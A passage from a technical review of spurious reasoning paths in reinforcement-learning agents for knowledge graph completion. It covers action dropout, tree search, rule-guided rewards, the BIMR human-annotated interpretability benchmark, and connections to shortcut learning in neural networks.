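| UMLS | 38.6 | 0.95 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 61.3 |
| Kinship | 85.2 | 0.9 | 75.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 |
| FB15K-237 | 19.7 | 0.5 | 38.2 | 35.1 | 31.0 |
| WN18RR | 2.2 | 0.1 | 43.8 | 45.7 | 39.1 |
| NELL-995 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 78.8 | 78.4 | 76.1 |

Removing dropout lowered the score on every graph, and by more than removing the soft reward did. On WN18RR the system did better without the soft reward. Lin and colleagues suggest that ConvE supplied more noise than information there, since path-based systems tend to outperform embedding models on that graph. But soft rewards from ComplEx did help, even though ComplEx was slightly less accurate than ConvE on its own, and they could not fully explain why.

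These figures probably understate the effect of dropout on the densest graphs, because false negatives also affect evaluation. In the development scores, a true answer counts as wrong if it belongs to the hidden test set. When Lin and colleagues recomputed the scores with the complete graph, the full system's score on UMLS rose from 73.0 to 95.1, and removing dropout lowered it by 18.9 points instead of 11.7.

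On the FB15K-237 test set, the full system reached an MRR of 40.7, compared with 29.3 for MINERVA and 43.5 for ConvE. On NELL-995 it scored 72.7, almost the same as MINERVA's 72.5.

None of this shows that the agent's paths became more reasonable. Lin and colleagues found that dropout increased the number of distinct paths the agent tried during training, but they did not examine whether those paths made sense. Accuracy may have risen for other reasons. An agent that tries more paths finds more rewards of every kind, and randomly blocking edges may also prevent overfitting. On FB15K-237, the version without dropout was the first to overfit.

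The soft reward slightly reduced the number of distinct paths. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward steers the agent away from noisy paths. They may be right, but an agent that has settled on a shortcut would also try fewer paths.

Lin and colleagues also tried a dropout rate of 1.0 on UMLS and Kinship, which makes every training walk completely random, so an early spurious success can't bias later exploration. The scores were slightly lower than with the rates in the table. They think random walks do well on these two graphs because the graphs are small, and report that larger graphs need the policy's guidance.

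### Entropy and tree search

Das and colleagues had already included a milder way to encourage exploration in MINERVA's training objective. They added the policy's entropy, multiplied by a small weight $\beta$, to reward the policy for spreading its probability over many links. If a policy chooses whole paths, as in the two-path example, the best policy under this objective gives a path with reward $R_i$ a probability proportional to $e^{R_i/\beta}$. Two paths with the same reward would then end up equally probable, however unequal their probabilities were at the start.

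In practice the entropy term has a weaker effect. Lin and colleagues considered weights of at most 0.1, and at such weights the reward can outweigh the term early in training, while the spurious path is becoming more probable than its alternatives. The term also acts only at entities the agent visits, so it can't even out the probabilities along a route the agent has stopped taking. A larger weight would spread probability over wrong answers as well. Dropout avoids this problem because it randomises the training walks but still allows the final policy to concentrate probability on its top choices. Lin and colleagues kept the entropy term in their system but found dropout more effective.

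Shen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *M-Walk*, went further and replaced the sampling of walks with a planned search. An agent on a known graph can look ahead, because it knows where every link leads. M-Walk uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that runs many simulated walks from the source entity and keeps a record of how each one turned out. At every entity, the search takes the link $a$ with the highest value of

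$$c\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)^{b}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{a'} N(s,a')}}{1 + N(s,a)} + \frac{W(s,a)}{N(s,a)},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that took the link, $W(s,a)$ is the total value they returned, and $b$ and $c$ are constants. The first term favours links that the policy considers likely and the search has rarely tried. The second favours links that have led to good results, according to the model's own estimate of whether the final entity is the answer.

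The search produces walks that the policy alone would rarely take. REINFORCE is designed for walks generated by the policy itself, so Shen and colleagues use Q-learning, which works with walks produced in any way. It estimates the future reward of each possible step, called the step's Q-value. The policy and the Q-values share the same parameters, so training one also changes the other.

M-Walk solved 99.0% of problems in a puzzle about measuring out milk with three containers, compared with 49.0% for REINFORCE. On ten relations from NELL-995, its mean average precision was 89.9, against 87.6 for MINERVA. M-Walk's neural network scored 88.9 when trained and tested the way MINERVA is, so the search accounts for only about one point.

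M-Walk's gain over MINERVA on WN18RR depends on which MINERVA score one uses. M-Walk had a Hits@1 of 41.4. MINERVA scored 35.1 when Shen and colleagues ran its published code, but Lin and colleagues quote 41.3 from the MINERVA paper, which leaves almost no difference.

Shen and colleagues' main evidence that the search works is that a larger share of its training walks earned a reward. They call these walks higher quality, but only because they reached the answer. A search that finds more rewarded walks will also find more spurious ones. One of their example paths, for the home stadium of the football coach Jim Zorn, goes from Zorn to the Super Bowl and then follows a link to teams that have won it. Many teams have won the Super Bowl, so the link does not identify Zorn's team.

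Most of M-Walk's mistakes on WN18RR were also failures of coverage, in which the search never reached the right answer. When the search did reach it, M-Walk ranked it first about 80% of the time. Shen and colleagues therefore proposed to work on reaching the answer more often.

### Imitating short, common paths

Lin and colleagues had ruled out teaching the agent from examples before training it with rewards, because no one has a set of correct paths for it to copy. Li and Cheng (2019), in *DIVINE*, got around this by taking examples from the graph automatically. Their framework can train either DeepPath's agent or MINERVA's, and for each query relation it works as follows:

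1. For every pair of entities that the relation is known to connect, a search finds the shortest other path between them.
2. The system removes the entities and counts how often each relation path occurs. It keeps the five most frequent as demonstrations.
3. To suit the demonstrations to a particular source entity, it prefers those whose first relation is available there. If there are too few, it adds the candidates most similar to them.
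4. The agent generates paths of its own, and a second neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell these from the demonstrations.
5. The agent earns a reward if its paths reach the target and the discriminator scores them higher than random noise. The reward grows with the score, so the agent learns to produce paths that resemble the demonstrations.

Two successful paths can now earn different rewards, which neither the soft reward nor action dropout allows. But the comparison is rather coarse. The discriminator scores paths in packages of five, so a poor path benefits from being in a good package. The system also represents each path as the sum of its relations' embeddings, so it can't distinguish two paths that have the same relations in a different order.

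The results depended heavily on the agent. With DeepPath on FB15K-237, mean average precision rose from 57.2 to 65.8. Using the five most frequent shortest paths alone, without adapting them to the source entity, raised it to 64.0. With MINERVA, which has to find the answer itself, Hits@1 rose only from 21.7 to 22.3 on FB15K-237 and from 66.3 to 66.8 on NELL-995.

Li and Cheng prefer short paths because they tend to express a more direct connection, while longer paths are more likely to contain worthless steps. This works well in the graph with Tom and MIT, where the search would find the two-step teacher and friend paths and leave out the three-step stranger path. Keeping only frequent paths also removes many spurious paths that work for one query by coincidence and fail on similar ones.

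But a short, frequent path isn't necessarily a good reason for an answer. DeepPath's two-step route from athlete to sport to team connects nearly every athlete to the right team, but also to every other team in that sport. Li and Cheng count how often a path connects known pairs and ignore how often it leads elsewhere, so this path could easily become a demonstration. Their method is a selective form of answer-derived supervision, which treats paths as correct training examples because they reach a known answer.

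### Rewarding rule confidence

Rule confidence reflects how often a rule fails. If a sport has 30 teams and each athlete plays for one, the athlete-to-sport-to-team rule has a confidence of about 0.03. Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2020) made confidence part of the reward in RuleGuider, the system described in *Learning Collaborative Agents with Rule Guidance for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*. They also split the walker into two agents. At each step, a relation agent chooses which kind of link to follow and an entity agent chooses the entity, so each has fewer options.

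Training has four stages. First, Lei and colleagues train an embedding model for soft rewards, as Lin and colleagues did. Next, a program called AnyBURL samples paths from the graph, turns them into general rules and computes each rule's confidence. They keep rules with a confidence above 0.15, and smooth the scores so that a rule with few cases behind it does not rank too high. In the third stage, the relation agent practises alone and its only reward is the confidence of the rule that matches its relation path. Whether it reaches the answer makes no difference. Finally, both agents train together with the reward

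$$R = \lambda R_r + (1 - \lambda) R_h,$$

where $R_r$ is the rule confidence and $R_h$ is Lin and colleagues' reward for the answer, including the soft part.

The two-path example shows why the third stage matters. Suppose the spurious path has a rule confidence of 0.15 and the reasonable one 0.75, with starting probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01 as before. Under the confidence reward alone, the spurious path still gets the larger push at first, 0.013 against 0.007. But once the agent's average reward passes 0.15, the spurious path earns less than average, and training begins to lower its probability.

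This correction almost disappears in the fourth stage. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 on FB15K-237 and NELL-995, where the spurious path would receive a reward of 0.915 and the other path 0.975. Training would make the spurious path less likely only if the average reward rose above 0.915. On WN18RR, where mined rules are much more accurate, they set $\lambda$ to 0.65.

At the end of each of these two stages, Lei and colleagues measured how often the system's top-ranked walk on development queries followed a mined rule.

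| Stage | WN18RR | NELL-995 | FB15K-237 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on rule confidence | 69.2% | 44.9% | 46.1% |
| After joint training | 40.7% | 24.5% | 41.5% |

They describe this as abandoning "a few rules" to reach more answers, but the share fell by more than two fifths on WN18RR and NELL-995. The paths that replaced the rules are not necessarily spurious, since a mined set can miss good rules. Still, the agent moved away from its guidance when the reward for answers returned, even on WN18RR, where $\lambda$ was much larger.

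The effect on accuracy was small. With ComplEx as the embedding model, RuleGuider had a Hits@1 of 44.3 on WN18RR, 66.4 on NELL-995 and 31.3 on FB15K-237. Lei and colleagues list Lin and colleagues' system at 42.5, 64.4 and 32.9. Lin and colleagues had reported 43.7 on WN18RR and 65.5 on NELL-995, and measured against those figures, RuleGuider's gains would be less than a point.

Removing the third stage lowered Hits@1 on the WN18RR development set from 42.9 to 41.8, so the rules contribute something. Their quality had little effect on accuracy, though. When Lei and colleagues lowered the minimum confidence from 0.15 to 0.10, 0.05 and 0, the scores were 42.4, 42.7 and 42.7. Human judges who compared the two systems' paths on FB15K-237 chose RuleGuider's in 63% of cases.

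In 2021, Hou and colleagues took a related approach with a system called RARL, which, according to Jiang and colleagues, uses high-quality mined rules to supervise the agent's policy. In general, an agent can learn from supervision which relation to prefer at a particular step, even if it has never completed the path by itself. A terminal reward can't provide that guidance, so supervision would help with the exploration problem.

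Jiang and colleagues observe that no one had measured how action dropout and RARL's supervision affect spurious paths, because the field had no metric for how spurious a path is.

### When the rule is itself a shortcut

All of this guidance comes from the same graph that supplies the answers, so a mined rule can reproduce the regularities that mislead the agent. *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Lin and colleagues' system, which correctly answered "natural causes" for the actor Chuck Connors's manner of death but used a path through Los Angeles. The city has no bearing on how he died. The path works because many people in the graph were born and died in Los Angeles, and most people die of natural causes.

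A rule miner could easily accept a rule of this kind. Suppose a rule goes from a person to their birthplace, then to people who died there, and finally to how they died. If each city leads to four different manners of death and one is right for each person, the rule has a confidence of 0.25. This is well above RuleGuider's threshold, so the agent would earn a reward for following the rule.

One reply to this objection is that a rule's confidence comes from many cases, so a path that worked only once will usually score badly. The threshold also removes paths like the one from an athlete to every team in the sport. Lv and colleagues found that rule guidance somewhat raised the paths' human-based scores, although they warn that a rule's confidence and its reasonableness do not always match.

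These remedies are weakest for relations that the graph gives little basis for inferring. Lv and colleagues say that a reasonable path is hard to find for cause of death, for example. The most confident rule for such a relation may well be a statistical shortcut, and the agent can't learn a better path from either the rules or the reward. It also can't decline to answer, because every walk has to end at some entity, and a guess that is right a quarter of the time earns more reward than one that is never right.

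## What human annotators found when they read the paths

Until 2021, the evidence that an agent's paths could serve as explanations was mostly hand-picked examples. Lei and colleagues had asked people which of two systems gave better paths, but the better path can still be poor. Lv and colleagues then measured how often a correct answer comes with a sound path. Annotators judged more than 60% of the paths from Lin and colleagues' agent, later called MultiHop, to be unreasonable.

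The path is supposed to let a person check an inferred fact. Lv and colleagues describe someone who reads the path and adds the fact to the graph if the path makes sense. If most paths to correct answers make no sense, that person has to reject many true facts or stop checking.

The form of a path doesn't show whether it is sound. Lv and colleagues call this path reasonable: the musician Bob Seger is a pianist, Beethoven was also a pianist, and Beethoven's instrument was the piano, so Seger plays the piano. The path about Chuck Connors's manner of death has the same form. Both go from one person to another who shares an attribute, then apply a fact about the second person to the first. Telling them apart requires knowing that pianists play the piano and that a city doesn't determine how people die.

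### Building the benchmark

Lv and colleagues wanted scores that would work for any model, so they built a benchmark called BIMR. Its graph, WD15K, takes most of its entities from FB15K-237. It takes its relations from Wikidata because their names are easier to read than Freebase names such as "/american_football/player_rushing_statistics/team" (quoted in *Rule2Text*). WD15K has 15,817 entities, 182 relations and 176,524 triples. About 8,800 of the triples (5%) form the test set.

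For each test triple, Lv and colleagues collected every path of up to three steps from the source to the target in the training graph. They found about 16 million paths, or roughly 1,800 per triple. They then removed the entities from the paths, assuming that a path's reasonableness depends mostly on its relations. This left 96,019 rules.

There were still too many rules to annotate in full, so the researchers used the rule miner AnyBURL to sort them into three groups, and experts scored 500 rules from each.

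| Group | Rules | Paths | Average score of the 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined, confidence of 0.01 or more | 15,458 | 14.8 million | 0.216 |
| Mined, confidence below 0.01 | 5,534 | 0.7 million | 0.005 |
| Not mined | 75,027 | 0.8 million | 0.069 |

Only the first group received full annotation. Every rule in the other two groups simply got its group's average, 0.005 or 0.069.

For each rule in the first group, Lv and colleagues sampled up to ten real paths, 102,694 in all, and had ten annotators judge each one. Annotators saw each path as a diagram and marked it reasonable (1 point), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). The labels were less accurate when Lv and colleagues tried two or four options. A rule's score is the average over its sampled paths, and every other path that follows the rule gets the same score.

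For example, one rule infers a musician's instrument from the instruments that people in the same occupation use, and it scored 0.9. Another infers that a film's cast includes the producer's spouse. It scored 0, although it correctly places Julie Andrews in two films produced by her husband, Blake Edwards.

### Three measures

Let $N$ be the number of test triples and $n$ the number for which the model finds at least one path from the source to the target. For each of those $n$ triples, take the path $p_i$ that the model itself ranks highest, and let $S(p_i)$ be its score in the benchmark. Then

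$$\text{PR} = \frac{n}{N}, \qquad \text{LI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(p_i), \qquad \text{GI} = \text{PR} \times \text{LI}.$$

Path recall (PR) measures how often the model finds any path to the right answer. Local interpretability (LI) is the average reasonableness of those paths, and global interpretability (GI) is the product of PR and LI. Suppose a model finds paths for 8 of 10 test triples, and the paths' reasonableness scores are 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and four zeros. PR is 0.8, LI is 2.6/8, or 0.325, and GI is 0.26.

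Lv and colleagues used a generous standard, counting a path as found if any of the 512 walks an agent kept per query ended at the right answer. MINERVA found a path for 70.7% of test triples but ranked the right answer first for only 37.5%. Almost half of its LI score therefore comes from paths to answers that it did not rank first.

### The scores

The table gives the main results, scored out of 100. MultiHop and RuleGuider each appear three times, once for each embedding model used to compute their soft rewards: DistMult, ConvE and TuckER.

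| Model | Hits@1 | PR | LI | GI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 37.5 | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| MultiHop (DistMult) | 41.8 | 89.4 | 30.6 | 27.4 |
| MultiHop (ConvE) | 24.3 | 91.2 | 27.0 | 24.6 |
| MultiHop (TuckER) | 20.9 | 91.3 | 28.8 | 26.3 |
| DIVINE | 27.0 | 67.0 | 33.0 | 22.1 |
| RuleGuider (DistMult) | 38.8 | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| RuleGuider (ConvE) | 38.0 | 88.7 | 30.2 | 26.8 |
| RuleGuider (TuckER) | 13.8 | 74.3 | 33.3 | 24.7 |
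| AnyBURL | 45.9 | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| NeuralLP | 19.0 | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 |
| Best available path | – | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

The agents' LI scores range from 27.0 to 34.3, which fits the opening finding. If 60% of an agent's paths were unreasonable, 20% partially reasonable and 20% reasonable, its LI would be 30.

The group averages above suggest that a path drawn at random from the 16 million would score roughly 20, assuming that rules with many paths are about as reasonable as rules with few. So the agents choose only slightly better than chance among the paths that lead to a right answer.

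Accuracy is a poor guide to path quality. MultiHop with DistMult ranks the right answer first twice as often as MultiHop with TuckER, but their LI scores are within two points of each other. RuleGuider with TuckER has the lowest Hits@1 in the table but a better LI than any version of MultiHop.

Early remedies guided by mined rules or frequent paths helped a little. RuleGuider's LI was 3.2 to 4.5 points higher than MultiHop's with the same embedding model, and DIVINE's was also higher. With TuckER, though, RuleGuider found paths for far fewer triples, so its GI was lower than MultiHop's.

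AnyBURL did better than every agent on accuracy, path recall and LI. It tries its mined rules in order of confidence and gives the path that matches the best one, rather than learning to walk the graph. Lv and colleagues conclude that future agents should make better use of rules.

NeuralLP, which learns rules with a neural network, has an LI of 80.4, but this covers only the 10.2% of test triples for which it finds a path. It offers only high-confidence rules as explanations, and for most triples none of those rules matches a real path in the graph. Its Hits@1 of 19.0 is higher than its path recall, so it ranks many right answers first without finding a path to them. Its LI can exceed the 63.4 in the last row because that figure averages over almost all test triples, including the hard ones for which NeuralLP finds no path. LI is therefore a fair comparison only between models with similar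 path recall.

### When the graph has no good path

Lv and colleagues computed the last row of the table by taking the highest-scoring path for each test triple. This gives an upper bound, the score of a model that always picks the most reasonable path to the right answer. RuleGuider's best GI, 30.6, is 51.7% lower than this bound.

The bound itself is an average score of only 0.634. Since no path can score more than 1, at most 63.4% of the test triples have a path with a perfect score. For at least 36.6%, even the best path of up to three steps is flawed.

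The training triples come from the same random split, so this is probably true of many of them too. On such a query, an agent rewarded only for the correct answer has to take a questionable path to earn the reward. Action dropout and tree search can't help, because there is no better path to find. The agent learns to take the questionable path, and because it uses the same parameters for all queries, it may then take similar paths where a good one exists.

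The bound also allows a rough split of the blame. MultiHop with DistMult has an LI of 30.6, which is 69.4 points below a perfect score. The graph accounts for about 36.6 of those points, and the remaining 32.8 come from the agent choosing a worse path than the best available. (The split is approximate because MultiHop finds no path for about a tenth of the triples.)

The bound is uncertain because the scoring biases it in both directions. Any fully reasonable rule among the 75,027 that AnyBURL did not mine still gets a score of only 0.069, which lowers the bound. Taking the best of some 1,800 paths per triple raises it, because this favours rules that the annotators happened to overrate.

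The shortage of good paths may be worse on FB15K-237. In *SQUIRE*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2022) applied the same three grades to paths from that graph. Their system is a transformer trained without reinforcement learning to translate a query into a path. For 100 random test queries, they graded each model's top path to the right answer and gave a score of 0 if there was none, so the result is closer to GI than to LI.

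MINERVA scored 12.5, MultiHop 15.6 and SQUIRE 20.8. Only 2.1% of MINERVA's paths, 2.1% of MultiHop's and 7.3% of SQUIRE's were fully reasonable. All these percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 96, so SQUIRE probably had 7 fully reasonable paths and the other two models had 2 each, too few to say much about which model is better.

Bai and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to gaps in the graph. While annotating, they observed that more than 70% of the queries had no reasonable path because the relevant entities and links were missing. They don't describe a systematic search, so this figure is less firm than the bound for WD15K.

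### Human scores and rule confidence

Annotation on this scale is expensive, and the labels apply only to WD15K. Lv and colleagues therefore tested whether rule confidence could replace human scores. They mined rules with four programs and sorted each program's rules into the three grades, using the two confidence thresholds that best matched human labels. They counted any rule that the program had not mined as unreasonable.

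To compare both kinds of benchmark with direct human judgement, the researchers sampled 300 paths to correct answers from each model, mixed them and gave each path to three annotators. They kept a path only if at least two annotators agreed. The table shows some of the resulting GI scores.

| Model | Direct reading | Annotated benchmark | AnyBURL's rules | AMIE+'s rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 25.3 | 19.8 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
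| MultiHop (DistMult) | 29.1 | 27.4 | 11.1 | 5.7 |
| DIVINE | 23.4 | 22.1 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| RuleGuider (DistMult) | 30.1 | 30.6 | 10.8 | 3.3 |

Averaged over all the models, the annotated benchmark differed from the direct reading by 1.8 points. The gap was 11.8 points with AnyBURL's rules and 16.7 to 18.5 points with the other three programs' rules.

The confidence-based scores for the agents were far too low, and the path about Bob Seger suggests a likely reason. Its relations lead from Seger to every other pianist and then to every instrument any of them plays, so most of its predictions would be wrong and its confidence would be low. The human reader sees only one path, from a pianist to a piano. The rule miner's confidence score may be the better measure here of whether the relations support the answer, but it can't capture the connection that the reader recognises.

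Lv and colleagues suggest that the confidence-based scores can still help compare models. Their results give limited support to this. DIVINE and MultiHop tie at 11.1 with AnyBURL's rules, but their scores differ by almost six points when annotators read the paths directly.

### One score for a whole rule

The benchmark's largest simplification is that it gives every path that follows a rule the same score. Rules in the first group have nearly 1,000 paths each on average, and annotators read at most ten per rule. A path's reliability can also depend on its entities. For example, a rule that places a country in its neighbour's region is safer for Paraguay, whose neighbours are all in South America, than for Egypt.

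The direct reading by annotators is somewhat reassuring because they judged actual paths. With 300 paths per model, a GI score would typically vary by about two points by chance alone, so an average gap of 1.8 is no larger than expected if the simplification did no harm.

But two models had gaps too large to be due to chance. MINERVA scored 5.5 points higher in the direct reading than in the benchmark, and the rule miner AMIE+ scored 5.9 points lower. MINERVA was slightly ahead of MultiHop with ConvE or TuckER in the direct reading but well behind both in the benchmark. The benchmark can show that agents' paths are mostly poor, but it can't reliably rank agents whose scores are a few points apart.

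AnyBURL also came first in the direct reading, with a GI of 35.9 against 30.1 for the best agent. This suggests that its lead was not just a result of its own confidence scores determining which rules the annotators read.

### What counts as reasonable

Human scores also depend on what annotators take "reasonable" to mean. Two paths in the benchmark lead to the conclusion that a singer plays the guitar because the singer is a guitarist and guitarists use guitars. The one about Sheryl Crow scored 1, and the one about Carly Simon scored 0.5. Lv and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed.

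Some scores are hard to defend. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCE*, who reran the benchmark and obtained a far lower LI for MultiHop, print several of its human-scored examples. One rule infers a film's cast from the cast of another work by the same production company, and it scored 1. Two paths concern the European Union's diplomatic relations with Bangladesh:

- Austria is part of the EU, Pakistan has relations with Austria, and Pakistan has relations with Bangladesh. This scored 1.
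- Hungary is a member of the EU, Hungary borders Slovakia, and Bangladesh has relations with Slovakia. This scored 0.

Neither path establishes the conclusion, but the second at least ends with a direct tie between Bangladesh and an EU member.

Research on how people judge rules suggests that some of these errors could be systematic. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish justifiable rules, which are consistent with what one already knows, from plausible rules, which a user is likely to accept as an explanation. They collected nearly 3,000 plausibility judgements from 390 people in four domains. People showed no general preference for short rules, and in two domains they preferred longer ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate the preference for longer rules to biases such as the conjunction fallacy, in which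 people find a detailed claim more probable than a simpler one that it implies.

*Rule2Text* contains a hint of the same preference in rules mined from Freebase. Three annotators rated how logical 100 rules were on a scale from 1 to 3, and rules with two premises averaged 2.62, compared with 2.50 for rules with one. The difference is small, and the longer rules may have been better. Overall, these rules scored much higher than a typical rule in WD15K, probably because they were the ones that reproduced the largest share of known facts in their graphs.

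If annotators reward persuasive detail, they could overrate some three-step paths, and the agents' reasoning would then be worse than their LI indicates. Every path in the benchmark also ends at a true fact, so the reasoning may look better to annotators than it would to someone who didn't know the answer.

Bai and colleagues define the three grades as follows: a reasonable path is enough to deduce the fact, a partially reasonable path is not enough but correlates strongly with the fact, and an unreasonable path is irrelevant to it. A statistical shortcut could therefore earn half credit, but their annotation was sometimes stricter. In one path, Arthur Wellesley, the Duke of Wellington, is inferred to be male because he was a prime minister, as was Pierre Trudeau, who was male. This path scored 0, although the same route would usually give the right answer because most prime ministers have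 been men.

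## How spurious paths fit the wider pattern of shortcut learning

Rules like the one about Wellington, which usually give the right answer for a poor reason, occur throughout machine learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call them shortcuts, meaning decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as the real world.

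This definition comes from narrowing down the possible rules. Some rules fit the training data. Fewer also work on an ordinary test set, which researchers usually make by splitting the same data at random, and fewer still work on data that differs systematically from the training data. A shortcut works on the ordinary test set but fails on the different data, while the intended rule works on both.

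One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could make reasonable predictions without learning much about the disease.

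Language models also learn shortcuts based on grammatical patterns. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked a model where Paris is located, and it answered "France". It gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence of parts of speech. They then trained OLMo-2 models on facts phrased so that each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern. When they replaced key words with antonyms, the models still gave the original answer 90 to 93% of the time. When they put a fact into the pattern of a different kind of fact, the largest model's accuracy fell from 94% to 40%.

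That fall partly results from the design. The sentences stated only that two things were associated, so the pattern was often the best clue to which fact the question was about. In these tests the models gave the original answer to nonsense strings only 13 to 24% of the time, so the Paris example is an extreme case.

### Coincidences and statistical shortcuts

The stranger path from Tom to MIT is a coincidence that works for one query but fails on similar ones, even in an ordinary test set, so Geirhos and colleagues would class it as overfitting. A statistical shortcut works often because it leads to a common answer or exploits another regularity in the data. It usually passes the ordinary test because the hidden triples come from the same graph and share its regularities, including any accidental leaks of test answers into the training data.

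More training queries tend to weaken coincidences, whose gradients cancel, but they reinforce shortcuts.

The path that Lv and colleagues found for Chuck Connors's manner of death, which goes through other people who died in Los Angeles, is a statistical shortcut. Suppose a graph contains 100 people, of whom 80 died of natural causes and 20 in accidents. An agent that picks a random person in the city will be right for about 68 of them, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. But it can learn to pick only people who died naturally, so that every walk ends at "natural causes" and it is right for 80. The city then has no effect on the answer, because any other city where someone died naturally would lead to the same one.

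Now suppose the graph records a cause of death, such as a heart attack, for 30 of the 100 people and links each cause to a manner of death. The path through the cause is sound and always gives the right answer, but it exists only for those 30 people.

| Policy | Right answers per 100 people | Right answers with a sound path |
|---|---|---|
| Always go through the city | 80 | 0 |
| Always go through the recorded cause | 30 | 30 |
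| Use the recorded cause if there is one, otherwise the city | 86 | 30 |

If the agent must use one route for everyone, the city route earns more reward, 0.8 against 0.3. Switching between the routes does better, assuming natural deaths are as common among the 30 as among the rest. But even the switching policy reaches 56 of its 86 right answers by the shortcut, because the graph has no better path for those people. The human upper bound on WD15K suggested a similar shortage of good paths.

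### When training finds the switch

The policy can distinguish people who have a recorded cause of death, because that link is among its choices at the source, but the reward only slightly favors using it. Of the 30 people who have the link, 24 died naturally, and for them both paths earn 1. Following the recorded cause earns more only for the other 6.

The softmax calculation from earlier shows how weak this advantage can be. Suppose that, on the queries about these 30 people, the policy takes the city path with probability 0.90, the recorded cause with probability 0.01, and useless paths otherwise. The average reward on these queries is 0.90 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.73. The push on the city path is 0.90 × (0.80 − 0.73) = 0.063, and the push on the recorded cause is 0.01 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.0027, so the city path's lead still grows even though it earns less reward.

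The city path's probability starts to fall only when the useless paths together have less than about half the probability of the recorded cause. By then the recorded cause may be too rare to appear in most batches of 20 walks. If both paths had started at 0.05, the recorded cause would have gained on the city path from the first update. So whether the agent learns to switch to the recorded cause depends heavily on whether it tries that path early.

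Image classifiers show a related effect called gradient starvation. Once a network predicts well from a few cues, the gradients for learning other cues shrink. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports networks that relied on a few coarse patterns even though the many finer patterns were more predictive. The rising average reward in the calculation above has a similar effect because it reduces the push on the recorded cause.

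*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) examines why networks learn shortcut features first, even though these predict the label less well than the intended features. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how gradient descent changes a very wide network. Shortcut features correspond to the kernel's largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them fastest. They are more available than the intended features, much as a common answer with many incoming links is more available to a graph walker.

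This preference can change. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes networks trained on collages of two images, either of which was enough to predict the label. Changing the activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, steered the networks towards one image or the other but did not eliminate shortcut learning.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a condition for when a network abandons a shortcut. They model learning as compression, in which the best rule gives the shortest total description of the training data. The total includes the bits needed to describe the rule and the bits needed to encode the labels with its help. On this account, a complex but more predictive rule replaces a simple one when the number of training examples exceeds

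$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}},$$

where $L$ is the length of a rule in bits and $D$ is the average number of excess bits per example that it leaves. If the complex rule takes 600 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch comes at 6,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. The networks had to judge whether a digit was below or above 5, and its colour was an easier but unreliable clue. Across variations of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. But more data sometimes favoured the less sound rule. In another version, networks with enough examples abandoned the digit's shape for watermarks, which predicted the label better in training but would not predict it in a new environment.

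In the invented graph, checking for a recorded cause changes the answer for only 6 people in 100. The saving per example is therefore small, so by this account the switch would need a lot of data. A graph walker faces a further obstacle because it generates its own examples, whereas Marty and colleagues assume a dataset that stays the same whatever the network learns. Once the walker stops following recorded causes, it learns almost nothing more about them from further training.

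### Why the answer does not determine the path

Even perfect training might not produce sound paths, because several policies may earn the highest possible reward. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. A path is not identifiable from an answer label, because a policy can answer Tom's query perfectly by always taking the teacher path, always taking the stranger path, or mixing them in any proportion.

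The number of policies that earn the full reward grows quickly with the number of queries. If ten queries have three successful paths each, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, ways to choose a successful path for every query. If only one path per query is sound, only one of these policies is sound on all ten queries. More training on the same queries would not reveal which one, because they all earn the same reward.

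*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same problem in neuro-symbolic predictors, where a neural network recognises concepts in an input such as an image, and fixed logical rules derive a label from those concepts. Training usually provides only the labels. In one example, a self-driving car's rules require it to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car still stops whenever it should, so the labels do not reveal the error.

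They call this a reasoning shortcut. Formally, it is a distribution over concepts that achieves the highest possible likelihood on the training labels but does not match the true concepts. They also show how to count the possibilities. Let $g$ be the true concepts, $\alpha(g)$ the network's reading of them and $\beta$ the rules that turn concepts into a label. If each input has definite concepts and each set of concepts has one label, the number of readings that fit the labels perfectly is

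$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\bigl\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\bigr\},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of readings the network can learn. One of these is correct, and the rest are reasoning shortcuts.

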